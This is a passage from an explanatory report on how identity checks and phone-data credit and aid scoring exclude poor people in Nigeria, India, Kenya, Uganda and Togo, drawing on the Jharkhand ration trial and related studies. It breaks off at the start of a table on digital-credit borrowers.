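Nigeria's worst recent disruption to identity checks followed the move to a new verification service. NIMC launched the service, NINAuth, in May 2025, and it was meant to give people more control over their data (Nairametrics' *NIMC launches NIN authentication service for secure and seamless verification* (2025)). When the telecom companies moved to it that summer, identity checks broke down and the companies suspended new SIMs, SIM replacements and number transfers across the country, according to allAfrica's *SIM Swap, Registration Temporarily Halted As Telcos Migrate to New NIMC System*. Eseaga (2025) reported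 on 23 July, in *Telcos Resume SIM Services as NIMC Concludes NINAuth Migration*, that service had resumed after weeks. Anyone who lost a phone in that time could not replace the SIM or receive the codes that banks and lenders send to it, so the outage at the ID register made even people with correct records fail the phone step.

An outage affects some institutions more than others. While the NIN portal was down for more than a week, customers queued at a Zenith Bank branch in Abuja, according to Legit.ng's *Nigerian Banks, Telcos Struggle as NIN Verification Portal Downtime*. Staff at a nearby Access Bank branch told Vanguard that they had been opening accounts all morning without problems. During an earlier outage, in 2022, NIMC blamed telecoms and banks for turning people away when a second verification method, which used a temporary code in place of the NIN, was still working (Nairametrics).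 NIMC had an interest in blaming others, but the complaint is plausible, since a backup method does little good if the clerk has never used it.

When a register does not respond, a lender can refuse everyone, wait, query a different register or accept weaker evidence. UIDAI lets institutions hold a request for up to 24 hours and send it when the connection returns, which suits a ration shop in a village with poor signal better than a lender that promises money in minutes. On the Account Aggregator network, lenders can use a health-check service from Sahamati to see whether a bank's systems are responding before they send an applicant through the network. The applicants they divert will probably have to upload a bank statement, so the lender is again relying on a document that anyone can forge. Outage reports are public, so a fraudster could wait to apply until the register is down.

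## Who fails the identity check

Some people fail a source check even when their identity is genuine and every database is running. Their ration card may not be linked to their ID number, their birth year may be recorded wrongly, or their fingertips may be too worn for the scanner. Few lenders or agencies know how many genuine people they turn away, because they seldom follow up. The best measurement comes from subsidised food shops in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand, where researchers visited the households.

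### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System entitles poor households to buy grain at 80 to 90 percent below the market price. A family shows its ration card at a licensed shop, where it can buy 5 kilograms a month for each member. In Jharkhand the full ration, including a little sugar, salt and kerosene, was worth about 595 rupees ($9) a month to the average household, or 14 percent of the rural poverty line. The shop's dealer can sell the same grain at the market price, so he profits by giving families less than their share or by claiming grain for families that do not exist.

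In August 2016 the state began giving dealers identity-checking machines. The dealer typed in the ration card number, and the screen listed the family members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to it. One of them scanned a finger, and in the four-fifths of shops that were online, the machine compared the print with the Aadhaar database. After three failed attempts, that person could ask for a code by text message. The dealer could not override the machine, and if nobody in the family had a linked number, the screen showed no names to choose from.

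For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) worked with the state to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the machines. Shops in 87 sub-districts got them first, and the other 45 sub-districts served as a control group. The researchers then surveyed about 3,800 households, a sample representing 15.1 million people, and compared the answers with government records of the grain sent to each shop. They call the gap between the value sent and the value received *leakage*.

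The fingerprint machines targeted a kind of fraud that was rare in Jharkhand. Leakage in the control areas was 20 percent, but fake families, or "ghosts", explained little of it. The team interviewed 97 percent of the sampled households and could confirm only 1.5 percent as ghosts. Most of the missing grain was meant for the 15 percent of households that received nothing in a given month, and nearly all of those households were real.

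Between January and March 2017 the machines did not measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before, but it made twice as many wasted trips to the shop, and the cost of collecting its rations, in time and fares, rose by 17 percent. The share of households that received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, but this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

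The overall rise in households receiving nothing is much more convincing alongside the results for the 23 percent of households that had no linked Aadhaar number before the trial. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest. They lost an average of 49 rupees' worth of food a month, about an eighth of what similar households received in the control areas, and their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points. Because they were 23 percent of all households, this accounts for 2.3 points of the overall rise, or almost all of it. Households with a linked number saw no significant change in what they received, and shops with weak mobile signal did no worse than others.

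The harm came mainly from a missing link between two databases. A mother with a valid ration card, a valid Aadhaar number and perfect fingerprints would still fail the check if no one had linked the two records.

### When the state cut the dealers' supplies

Until July 2017 the state sent every shop enough grain for all its cardholders each month, regardless of how much the dealer had sold. Once it had digital sales records from all its shops, it began subtracting from each shipment the grain that the dealer should still have had in stock. Officials called this *reconciliation*.

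Suppose a dealer receives 100 sacks a month and records sales of 85. After eight months his records show 120 sacks in stock, so the state sends him none and expects him to serve his customers from those. If he has already sold them on the black market, his customers have nothing to buy.

The reform reached all areas at once. By then, shops in the trial's first group had 11 months of sales records and control shops had only two, so the state assumed that the first group held more unsold grain (an average of 7.7 tonnes per shop, against 3.3 in control shops). The table shows what happened next.

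| | Shops with 11 months of records | Shops with 2 months of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in value of grain sent, first month | 37% | 19% |
| Part of that cut borne by households | 34% | 22% |
| Part borne by households, average over four months | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of people who received nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers used the last row to estimate how many people lost their food. If the districts outside the trial got their machines late, the 13-point rise applies to 6.25 million people and the 4.3-point rise to 8.85 million, for a total of about 1.2 million. If those districts got their machines early, the total is 1.7 million. Adding the nearly 300,000 people whom the fingerprint checks had already shut out gives the study's best-known result, that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access to benefits at some point. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar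 (2025) keep this figure in the version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*. It is extrapolated from a survey of fewer than 4,000 households, and "at some point" can mean a single missed month, but these families were poor enough to qualify for subsidised food.

The new records were also partly false. A dealer's next delivery now depended on the sales he recorded, so he and his customers both had reason to overstate them. When the researchers matched the machines' logs with the survey, they found that households had signed with real fingerprints for more grain than they took home.

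Families whose ration cards were not linked to Aadhaar also risked losing the cards. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 144,161 ration cards, 6 percent of the total and three times as many as in the previous two years. It deleted 36 percent of unlinked cards and 2 percent of linked ones. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 88 percent of the deleted cards belonged to real households, although the government described them as fake. By May 2018 more than 99 percent of cards had a linked Aadhaar number, probably in part because the state had deleted unlinked cards.

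### The dispute over corruption

Economists agree that the fingerprint checks by themselves were "pain without gain". Jean Drèze and co-authors had called them that in an earlier survey, and the trial confirmed it. Economists disagree about whether the whole episode reduced corruption.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi object that summaries of the study in newspapers and on social media gave the impression that an experiment had shown leakage falling. The experiment did not show this, because leakage fell only after reconciliation, which the state had not randomised, and the fall faded within three months. Complaints from dealers and cardholders led the government to suspend the reform after four months, and it did not try again until August 2018. Drèze and colleagues regard the brief improvement as "a temporary recovery of past leakages". For example, a dealer who hands out ten sacks in July that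 were left over from the spring narrows July's gap between grain sent and grain received, even if he is no more honest than before.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, accept that they should have told general readers which results came from the trial, but they stand by the finding. In July 2017, deliveries and leakage dropped abruptly for the reconciled goods, rice and wheat, but not for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The drop was larger in the areas randomly chosen to receive machines early. Before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas had also told the researchers that they expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72 percent, presumably because a licence would soon be worth less. The critics accept the estimate of harm from reconciliation, which uses the same method as the estimate of leakage.

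Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) ended the exchange by saying that their main concern had always been the lack of evidence for a lasting fall in leakage, not the method. The reform collapsed within months, so it could not provide that evidence.

The evidence that reconciliation caused the drop in July 2017 is strong, and nobody has offered another explanation. But a government deciding whether to copy Jharkhand needs to know what happens in the third year, and the critics are right that the study doesn't show this. It recorded only a few months of savings, about half of them at cardholders' expense, before the government backed down.

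### How much of the harm was avoidable

Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on two decisions about the transition, one of which was to charge dealers for grain that had gone missing before reconciliation began. Random assignment had given some shops much larger recorded stocks than others, so the researchers measured how the harm grew with recorded stock and extrapolated to a shop with none. They estimate that in such a shop, deliveries would have fallen by 59 rupees per ration card a month and leakage would have dropped by 77 percent. Households would have received about 7 rupees more, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

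Drèze and colleagues call this projection very speculative. It stays fairly close to the data, since 15 percent of shops had recorded stocks of less than a tenth of a month's supply, but it describes only the months of the experiment. Dealers who lost most of their illegal income for good might try to replace it, for example by taking a larger cut from each family's ration, as the critics say some Jharkhand dealers did in 2017.

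The second decision was to leave dealers without a manual override. The case is stronger here, because families with no linked Aadhaar number bore nearly all the losses from the fingerprint checks. India's Supreme Court had required states to provide an alternative when checks failed. Jharkhand used a text-message code, which depended on the same records as the fingerprint check. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) explains that few ration customers had a working phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record.

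Andhra Pradesh, in the south, had earlier introduced biometric cards for pensions and public-works wages over several years. After two years, officials were still making more than half of the payments without a biometric check. If a scan failed, they could take a fingerprint on paper or ask a trusted local official to vouch for the person. Leakage fell there too, and the savings went to the recipients. In surveys, 93 percent of people in Andhra Pradesh approved of the new system, against 44 percent in Jharkhand. The two states differed in other ways, and nobody randomly assigned the systems to them, so this comparison can't prove that letting officials override failed scans made the difference. But the results are consistent with the states' aims, which were to save money in Jharkhand and to improve the service in Andhra Pradesh.

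A link between databases can also be wrong rather than missing, so a labourer can pass every identity check and still go unpaid. In *MGNREGA and Aadhaar*, Munjuluri, Mantha and Chhatre (2019) studied public-works wages in Jharkhand that were misdirected in the Aadhaar-linked payment system.

### Older people and manual workers

Fingerprints fade with age and wear down from years of handling bricks or digging fields. Drèze and colleagues report that widows, older people and manual workers suffered most from the Jharkhand machines. They describe Olasi, a widow whose fingers the scanner may not read. Before reconciliation, the dealer gave her rice anyway, since it cost him nothing. Afterwards, any rice he gave her would be deducted from his next delivery. She also lives alone, so she cannot send someone else from her household to the shop.

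In 2018 the chief executive of UIDAI, which runs Aadhaar, told the Supreme Court that about 12 percent of identity checks for government services failed. That figure counts checks, and many people who fail once succeed on a second attempt or with a different finger. Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude* reports that the survey by Drèze and co-authors, which covered 890 households in 32 Jharkhand villages, found that up to 20 percent of those entitled to food missed out where every sale needed a biometric check. But in the trial's control areas, which had no fingerprint check, 15 percent of households got nothing in a typical month. The surveys define exclusion differently, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, much of that 20 percent would probably have missed out anyway, and the biometric check made an existing problem worse.

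Officials have responded by adding other biometrics. Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports that the food department in one Indian district has put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops, mainly for older people and labourers whose fingerprints do not scan. It also warns that anyone who has had a lens implanted since enrolling must update their Aadhaar record before collecting food. This probably refers to cataract surgery, which is most common among the older people the scanners are supposed to help.

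Face checks avoid the problems caused by worn fingerprints and eye operations, and UIDAI has promoted them heavily. It counted its two-billionth face check in August 2025. That total shows how popular the method is with the agencies that use it, but not how many people were wrongly rejected, or whether they were mostly old people with old photographs.

### The 2026 deadlines for ration cards

In 2026 Indian states again set deadlines for people on ration cards to complete *e-KYC*, which means confirming their identity electronically, usually with a biometric. Telangana made it compulsory by 31 July for a programme that covers about 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). Karnataka's deadline was 30 September, and Hruthin (2026) reports that people who missed it stood to lose their free rice. Kerala asked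 for more time in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

The central government planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October and give their holders three months to restore them through e-KYC, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that the first phase covers cards unused for six months and that the aim is to remove fake and ineligible ones. In August, officials in Jharkhand were already removing names from a list of people who had collected nothing for six months, according to Punjabi Jagran.

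Six months without a purchase is poor evidence that a family is fake or does not need the food, because a real family that has given up on a dishonest dealer has the same empty record in the database. In the Jharkhand trial, roughly one household in eight was real but had not collected its rations. Only 1 percent of these households told the researchers that they did not need the rations. The others had tried to collect them and failed, or had not tried because they expected to fail.

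Conditions have changed since 2017, and a smaller share of the unused cards may now belong to genuine families. The three-month window is an improvement on Jharkhand, where the state cancelled cards without telling the people who held them, according to Drèze and colleagues. But restoring a card requires the same kind of identity check that some of these families may have failed. The government could visit a few thousand of the households, as the researchers did, to find out how many are genuine before it cancels their cards.

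### Paying to correct a record in Nigeria

In Nigeria a person can have a number, a card and readable fingerprints and still fail the identity check because the register has her birth date wrong. In May 2025 the ID commission, NIMC, raised its fee for changing a birth date from ₦16,340 to ₦28,574, according to Nigerian Tribune's *NIN*. That is about $18, or two-fifths of the monthly minimum wage. For a trader who wants to borrow $50, the fee would be more than a third of the loan. Changing a name or address costs ₦2,000. The commission cited inflation of nearly 33 percent and running costs that the government doesn't fully cover.

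Lawyers immediately objected to the fee for correcting a date of birth. A director of the Data Privacy Lawyers Association told Nairametrics that under Nigeria's data-protection rules, people do not have to pay to correct errors that are not their fault. *NIMC gives condition to waive N28,574 Date of Birth correction fee* (Onyekachi, 2025) reports that two months later, the commission said that mistakes made by it or its agents are free to fix and that the fee applies only when someone requests a change based on new documents.

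That distinction is hard to apply. Suppose Hassana Bello, the Lagos trader, had no birth certificate when she enrolled, and the clerk guessed her birth year. Years later she gets a certificate and asks for a correction. Her request fits both descriptions, because the clerk made the error and Bello has a new document, and the commission decides which one applies. Unless she kept a copy of the enrolment form, she cannot show what she told the clerk.

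The other conditions are also strict. A change of birth date requires a certificate from the National Population Commission and is allowed only once, according to a 2024 guide by TechCabal. Changing the phone number on the record requires a police report, according to Nairametrics. These rules make identity theft harder, and the register would soon become less reliable if anyone could change a birth date freely. But they also burden people whose records are wrong, even when someone else made the mistake.

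In October 2026 ThisDay printed a reader's letter, *NIN Corrections as Barrier to Opportunities* (2026), that asked the government to consider correcting registration mistakes for free. The commission had said more than a year earlier that it already did this. One letter is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people who could use the waiver have not heard of it.

In Nigeria, a mismatch between graduates' records can go unresolved for years. The head of the Joint Admissions and Matriculation Board, which runs university entrance exams, estimated in October 2026 that mismatches between exam and NIN records could be keeping thousands of graduates out of the national youth service. Some had finished university four or five years earlier, according to Ayobami (2026), *JAMB moves to rescue graduates stuck for years over NIN data mismatch*. The board's new service lets candidates change its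 record to match the ID register, which is quick and spares them the NIMC fee. If the error is in the register, however, the service copies it into a second database, and a graduate who later tries to correct it will face two official records that contradict her.

### Citizens whom the register does not recognise

Some Kenyans face problems before they have an ID record to correct. Kenyans apply at 18 for a national ID card, which they need for a SIM and M-Pesa. For decades, officials put applicants from some communities through extra questioning, known as vetting, including Kenyan Somalis and the Nubians, whose ancestors came from Sudan as soldiers in the British colonial army. A committee might ask for a grandparent's papers, and applicants could wait months or years for a card that others received in weeks. In February 2025, President William Ruto announced an end to the extra vetting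 for border counties. His order does not by itself change what clerks in distant offices ask for, so its effect should be judged by how long new applicants wait.

Other Kenyan Somalis fail the check because the state has them on record as refugees. During droughts, some families in the north-east registered as refugees at the Dadaab camps to get food and schooling, often when their children were small. Those children's fingerprints went into the refugee database. When they turned 18 and applied for a Kenyan ID, the system matched their prints and officials refused them as foreigners. Haki na Sheria, a rights group in the region, has estimated that 40,000 or more people were registered twice.

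The fingerprint match was correct, and the applicant had registered at the camp, but officials drew the wrong conclusion from the record. A better scanner would only make the refusal more certain. These applicants need an official with the authority to consider other evidence of citizenship and clear the refugee entry.

In Uganda, people came to need a national ID card to get services they depend on to stay alive. *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a 2021 report by a human rights centre at New York University and two Ugandan groups, estimated that up to a third of adults had no card. The researchers interviewed women who had been turned away from health centres because they had no ID, and older people who could not collect the Senior Citizens' Grant, a small monthly pension. Interviews like these show how exclusion happens, but they cannot show what share of patients or pensioners it affects.

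The pension cases involve both identity and eligibility. The grant goes to people aged 80 and over, and officials use the ID record to establish age. Few Ugandans that old ever had a birth certificate, so the date on the card is often a guess. An 85-year-old woman whose record gives her age as 70 can pass the identity check and still be refused the pension.

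## How phone and payment records become a credit decision

A lender can still refuse a trader who passes every identity check if it doubts that she will repay. If she has no payslips and has never had a bank loan, the lender's main evidence is her phone and payment records. Software turns these records into a credit score, and the lender may decide on a $50 loan without any employee looking at her application.

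### From call logs to a cutoff

A telecom's record of a call lists the two phone numbers, the time, the duration and the mast that carried it. A busy trader's calls and mobile-money payments generate thousands of entries a year, and no single entry is much use for predicting whether she will repay a loan.

The software therefore reduces the entries to *features*, numbers that each describe one habit, such as how many calls she makes a day or how much her balance varies from week to week. Some features stand in for things the lender can't see. Lenders may read regular airtime top-ups as a sign of stable income, and the distance a person travels as a sign of how often she works, according to *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm.

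The lender then looks at past borrowers whose repayment it knows and searches for combinations of features associated with default. The traditional method, logistic regression, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. A newer method, the random forest, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Both methods give the lender a predicted probability of default for each new applicant, and the credit score is usually that probability on a different scale.

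To choose a cutoff, the lender weighs what it earns from a good loan against what it loses on a bad one. Suppose it charges a 10 percent fee on a $50 loan. It makes $5 if the trader repays and loses $50 if she pays nothing, so it breaks even when her chance of default is 5/55, or about 9 percent. It will refuse a trader whose predicted risk is 10 percent, although 90 out of 100 people like her would repay. If the fee were 20 percent, the break-even risk would be about 17 percent and she would get the loan. Real lenders also pay for the money they lend and recover part of some unpaid loans, but the principle is the same.

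### The test at a South American phone company

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019) was an early demonstration that phone records could predict default. A telecom in a middle-income South American country, where most customers paid in advance, wanted to move some of them to monthly bills. This meant giving each one about $30 of credit a month, and many had little or no credit history. The paper covers 7,068 customers who accepted the offer. About 11 percent of them fell more than 15 days behind, and the company cancelled their service.

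The data were unusually good for this purpose because the company made the offer to people with good, bad and nonexistent credit records, as long as they used their phones enough. Most lenders have no repayment data on the people they refused, so they cannot tell whether a different scoring rule would have done better.

Björkegren and Grissen had only the calls and texts from before each customer switched, typically 16 weeks' worth, and no payment data. They counted each person's calls and texts in many ways, such as by hour of the day or by contact, then calculated averages, spreads, trends and repeating cycles, producing about 5,500 features. The best single feature, which measured the rhythm of a person's texting, had a correlation of only 0.16 with repayment, so any useful prediction had to combine many weak features. They ignored who the contacts were because they were reluctant to let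 a person's friends affect her chance of a loan. Other scoring systems do use social connections. Blumenstock and Kohli (2023), in *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services*, mention people with more Facebook friends than others in their area as an example of a group that is more likely to repay.

The standard measure of accuracy is the *AUC* (area under the curve). If you pick at random one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the AUC is the chance that the model rated the defaulter as riskier. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

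| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-bureau records (best model) | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Phone records, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone records, random forest | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone records, random forest comparing people within the same week | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The column for the later period is closer to what a lender would experience, since a lender has to use last year's borrowers to judge this year's applicants. The phone models that looked best lost most of their advantage in that column. Their predictions apparently reflected some effects of particular weeks, such as a dip in everybody's repayment, as if they were differences between people. The model in the bottom row avoids this by comparing each customer only with others who switched in the same week. The later test also used shorter records and covered only one period, so its figures are rough.

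Under the cautious model in the bottom row, the riskiest fifth of customers were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. About 12 percent of the customers with credit-bureau records defaulted. If the company had accepted only the safer half of them, the default rate would have been 9.7 percent using the bureau's data and 8.3 percent using phone records, a modest gain of 14 fewer defaults per 1,000 customers accepted. The more important result here is for people with no bureau record, whom a bureau model can't score at all. The phone model worked about as well for them, and those it rated as safe had a default rate of only 6.6 percent.

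This result may not apply to a market trader. The customers were heavier phone users than average, and they owed a phone bill to a company that could cut them off, whereas a trader who defaults on a cash loan may keep her phone. Grissen also worked for a credit-scoring firm when the firm collected the data. However, when the researchers randomly deleted calls and texts to imitate lighter users, accuracy held up until spending fell to about $1 a month. The telecom later adopted a similar system, presumably because it expected to profit.

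### What scoring firms do now

Singhal and ElShazly compiled a list of 448 firms that score borrowers with data from outside the credit bureaus. About 82 percent mention using transaction data, such as bank statements, shop payments or mobile money. Only a fifth mention the kind of phone-use data that Björkegren and Grissen tested, and fewer than 2 percent mention social media.

Few of these firms use fully autonomous models. Many still use fixed rules, such as approving anyone who has bought more than $5 of airtime a month for six months. Others use hybrid systems. Manda, in Argentina, uses language software to sort a customer's transactions into categories, then applies fixed thresholds to the totals. Eshandi, in Zambia, is more automated. Its machine-learning score updates daily from mobile-money records, and the firm approves tiny loans without further checks when the score is above 0.9.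 The IFC report attributes the popularity of simpler models to regulation, cost and the difficulty of explaining a complex model's decisions.

The list comes mostly from websites, news articles and market databases, and more than half of the entries are for Europe and North America. Firms like to advertise their AI, so the real share of simple rules may be even higher. But decisions based on simple rules can also be made without a person. If a program applies the six-month airtime rule, it will refuse a trader with five months of top-ups as automatically as a neural network would.

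Some firms also use odd signals. Eshandi treats regular school-fee payments as a good sign and gambling as a bad one, and Vexi, a Mexican credit-card company, looks at how applicants type when filling in the form. The IFC report did not test whether the firms' models work, but it cites a large Mexican study in which adding phone and app data to a standard model raised its AUC by 12 points. That supports the general approach beyond the South American test.

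Hybrid models raise a fairness question because the lender can explain some decisions better than others. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, combined a simple scorecard with a machine-learning correction and tested the model on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The hard-to-explain correction made up a large part of the result more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18 percentage points, and more often for people with primary schooling or less, by 32 points. The rate was about the same for men and women.

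The gaps come partly from the measure, which compares the size of the correction with the size of the scorecard's prediction, so people with low predictions tend to land in the hard-to-explain group. The model predicted whether people had a bank account rather than whether they would default, because no public African dataset had both default records and the personal details the researchers needed. Rural and less-schooled people are less likely to have accounts, so they would get low predictions. Still, the correction raised the AUC by only 0.015, a small gain given that a lender will struggle to explain the resulting decisions to the people it refuses.

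### Why a thin file leads to refusal

Suppose a lender rates each month of a trader's payment records, on a scale where the average applicant's long-run level is 50. Applicants really do differ, with a standard deviation of 10 around that average. Any one trader's months vary much more than that, with a standard deviation of 30, because a month can include a festival, an illness or a broken phone. The lender's best estimate of her long-run level is

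estimate = μ + w(x̄ − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here μ is the average for all applicants (50), x̄ is the trader's average over the months the lender has seen, τ is the spread between people (10), σ is the spread between one person's months (30), and n is the number of months. The weight w is the share of the difference between the trader and the average applicant that the lender should treat as real. It starts close to 0 and approaches 1 as the record gets longer.

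The lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 58, and this trader's monthly figures average 65. The table shows how the decision depends on the length of her record. The last column gives the share of all applicants who would pass, assuming both kinds of variation follow a bell curve.

| Months of records | Weight w | Her estimate | Decision | Share of all applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
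| 1 | 0.10 | 51.5 | Refused | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 56.0 | Refused | 10.3% |
| 12 | 0.57 | 58.6 | Approved | 14.5% |
| 24 | 0.73 | 60.9 | Approved | 17.4% |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. She passes the cutoff in the eleventh month, and to pass after one month she would need a rating of 130. About 21 percent of applicants truly belong above the cutoff, but with one month of records the lender can identify almost none of them. One good month is weak evidence, so the lender isn't making a mistake. Few lenders would write down this formula, but any model that predicts accurately has to do something similar.

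The formula is harder on people with irregular incomes. A clerk on a monthly salary might average 65 with a spread between months of 15 instead of 30, and she would pass after three months. A trader with the same average whose sales swing with the seasons might have a spread of 45, and she would need 24 months. Informal workers are therefore at a disadvantage even when a lender has their complete payment records.

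A thin file leads to refusal only because the average applicant falls below the cutoff. If μ were 60, the lender would approve applicants with no records and about 74 percent of those with one month of records, refusing only those whose month rated below 40. This is one reason digital lenders often start customers on very small, expensive loans. The high fee lowers the cutoff, the small amount limits the loss, and repayment adds to the file. India's loans for street vendors, which grow as the vendor repays, work similarly, but without the high fee.

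A lender might use a separate average, μ, for each district or occupation. With one month of records, 90 percent of the estimate comes from μ, so two traders with identical records could get different credit decisions because one lives in a district where other people defaulted.

Anything that breaks the link between a person and her records leaves a lender with no history to assess. For example, a trader who loses her SIM and registers a new number may look like a newcomer to a lender that searches by phone number.

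### Gaming the score

Borrowers have a reason to change whatever the lender measures. If they learn that a lender favors people who send a lot of texts, they can send more, and the number of texts stops predicting repayment. Lenders usually respond by keeping their rules secret and updating them from time to time, so traders often can't find out what to improve after being refused a loan.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried to write a rule that would still work after people had seen it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded their phone use, as digital lenders' apps do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered cash instead. In some weeks the app paid users for a particular behaviour, such as 3 shillings per text sent, so that the researchers could measure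 how easily people could change it. In other weeks it offered users up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the software classified them as, say, high earners.

People could change some habits far more easily than others. Each extra US cent per text added about 25 texts a week, but each extra cent per person called in working hours added only half a person. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than complicated measures such as the variation in call length.

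If a rule pays a user β for each call, and changing her number of calls by d takes effort worth ½αd² to her, she gains most when d = β/α. A behaviour with a low α will therefore change a lot. The standard rule for spotting high earners paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The estimates of α were 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so someone who knew the rule would make about one more call (0.625/0.591) and send about 11 fewer texts (0.395/0.035).

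The researchers' rule chooses the weights that give the smallest error after people have made these changes. It kept the weight on calls almost the same, at 0.542, but cut the weight on outgoing texts to 0.107. The table shows the typical error in the payments across the traits they tried to estimate (income, intelligence and overall phone activity).

| | Users did not know the rule | Users knew the rule |
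|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Manipulation-proof rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that openness raises error by about 8 percent, comparing the error of their own rule when published ($4.31) with that of the standard rule when secret ($4.00). But their rule was more accurate than the standard one even when both were secret, so a lender already using it would see its error rise by about 13 percent if it published the rule. Increases of 8 or 13 percent are both much smaller than secretive lenders might fear.

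It is less certain that this would hold for loans. Each rule used only three behaviours, the comparisons rest on a few hundred person-weeks, and phone use explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income to begin with. A fraudster seeking a loan would also try harder than a volunteer with $10 at stake.

Features that are hard to fake can also be unfair. Calls are a safer measure than texts partly because they cost more, but that also makes them harder for poor applicants to afford. Some of what lenders might call gaming is useful. If a trader asks her customers to pay by phone so that she can qualify for a loan, the payments are still real and the lender learns something true about her income.

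### Choosing who gets aid in Togo

Governments have used the same methods to decide who is poor. When Covid-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government started an emergency cash programme called Novissi, but had no register of poor households and no time to build one. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it extend the programme to the countryside with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, as described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (its smallest districts). Then they surveyed phone users there, trained a model to predict poverty from phone records, and applied it to customers of both of Togo's phone networks.

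Applicants registered by answering a short text-menu survey on their phones, and those who qualified received monthly mobile money payments for five months, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021). The programme had enough money for 29 percent of people in the 100 cantons. The table shows what share of the poorest 29 percent each method would have missed, both in those cantons and in a hypothetical nationwide programme.

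| Method | Poor people missed, 100 cantons | Poor people missed, nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
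| Household survey of assets and living conditions | Not tested | 37% |

The phone model was the best option Togo had for the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. Nationwide, giving the money to farm workers would have worked slightly better than using the model. A full household survey would have outperformed both, but Togo could not carry one out during the pandemic.

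When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to poor people fell by 10 to 14 percent, which erased most of the model's advantage over choosing recipients by district. The model's accuracy also varied by region, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

The error rates in the table come from surveys of people with phones, so they leave out people without one. In the 2018–2019 national survey, 65 percent of adults had a phone, but the share was 71 percent among rural men and only 33 percent among rural women. The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they tested only households with phone records. A rural woman without a phone, however poor, could receive Novissi's payments only if she could borrow a phone and had her own SIM card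 to register.

The programme lost many other people before the model ranked anyone. The 100 cantons had about 529,000 registered voters. About 245,000 phone users tried to register for the programme, and 177,000 succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 27 percent of registrations had no matching phone records, probably because people had bought a new SIM or registered with one they rarely used. That leaves about 129,000 people for the model to score, at most a quarter of the voters. A better algorithm would not have helped the other three-quarters, although some of them were not poor enough to qualify or did not want to apply.

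A lender normally treats a missing record as a reason to refuse, but an aid agency can treat it as a sign of need. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in 80 poor villages in Afghanistan, where 72 percent of the poorest households and 88 percent of the others had a phone. Choosing recipients by phone records was nearly as accurate as using a survey of assets or spending when households without phones came first, but barely better than choosing at random when they came last. However, people may hide their phones once they know that households without them come first. In Togo, this rule would also have required another way to deliver the money, because Novissi paid people through their phones.

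## Who gained access to digital credit and who did not

Lenders that score people on phone and payment records have reached many borrowers whom banks ignored, but seldom the poorest. The borrowers in most studies are young adults with much more schooling than others in their countries. In India, which has the best loan data, most of the extra lending that followed the spread of digital payments went to people with good credit histories.

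### Who borrows

*The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) reviewed eight studies of phone-based loans. The table describes the seven samples for which the review had details.

| Country | People in the sample | Women | Average age | Years of schooling | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Mobile-money users near M-Shwari's score cutoff | 52% | 30.5 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
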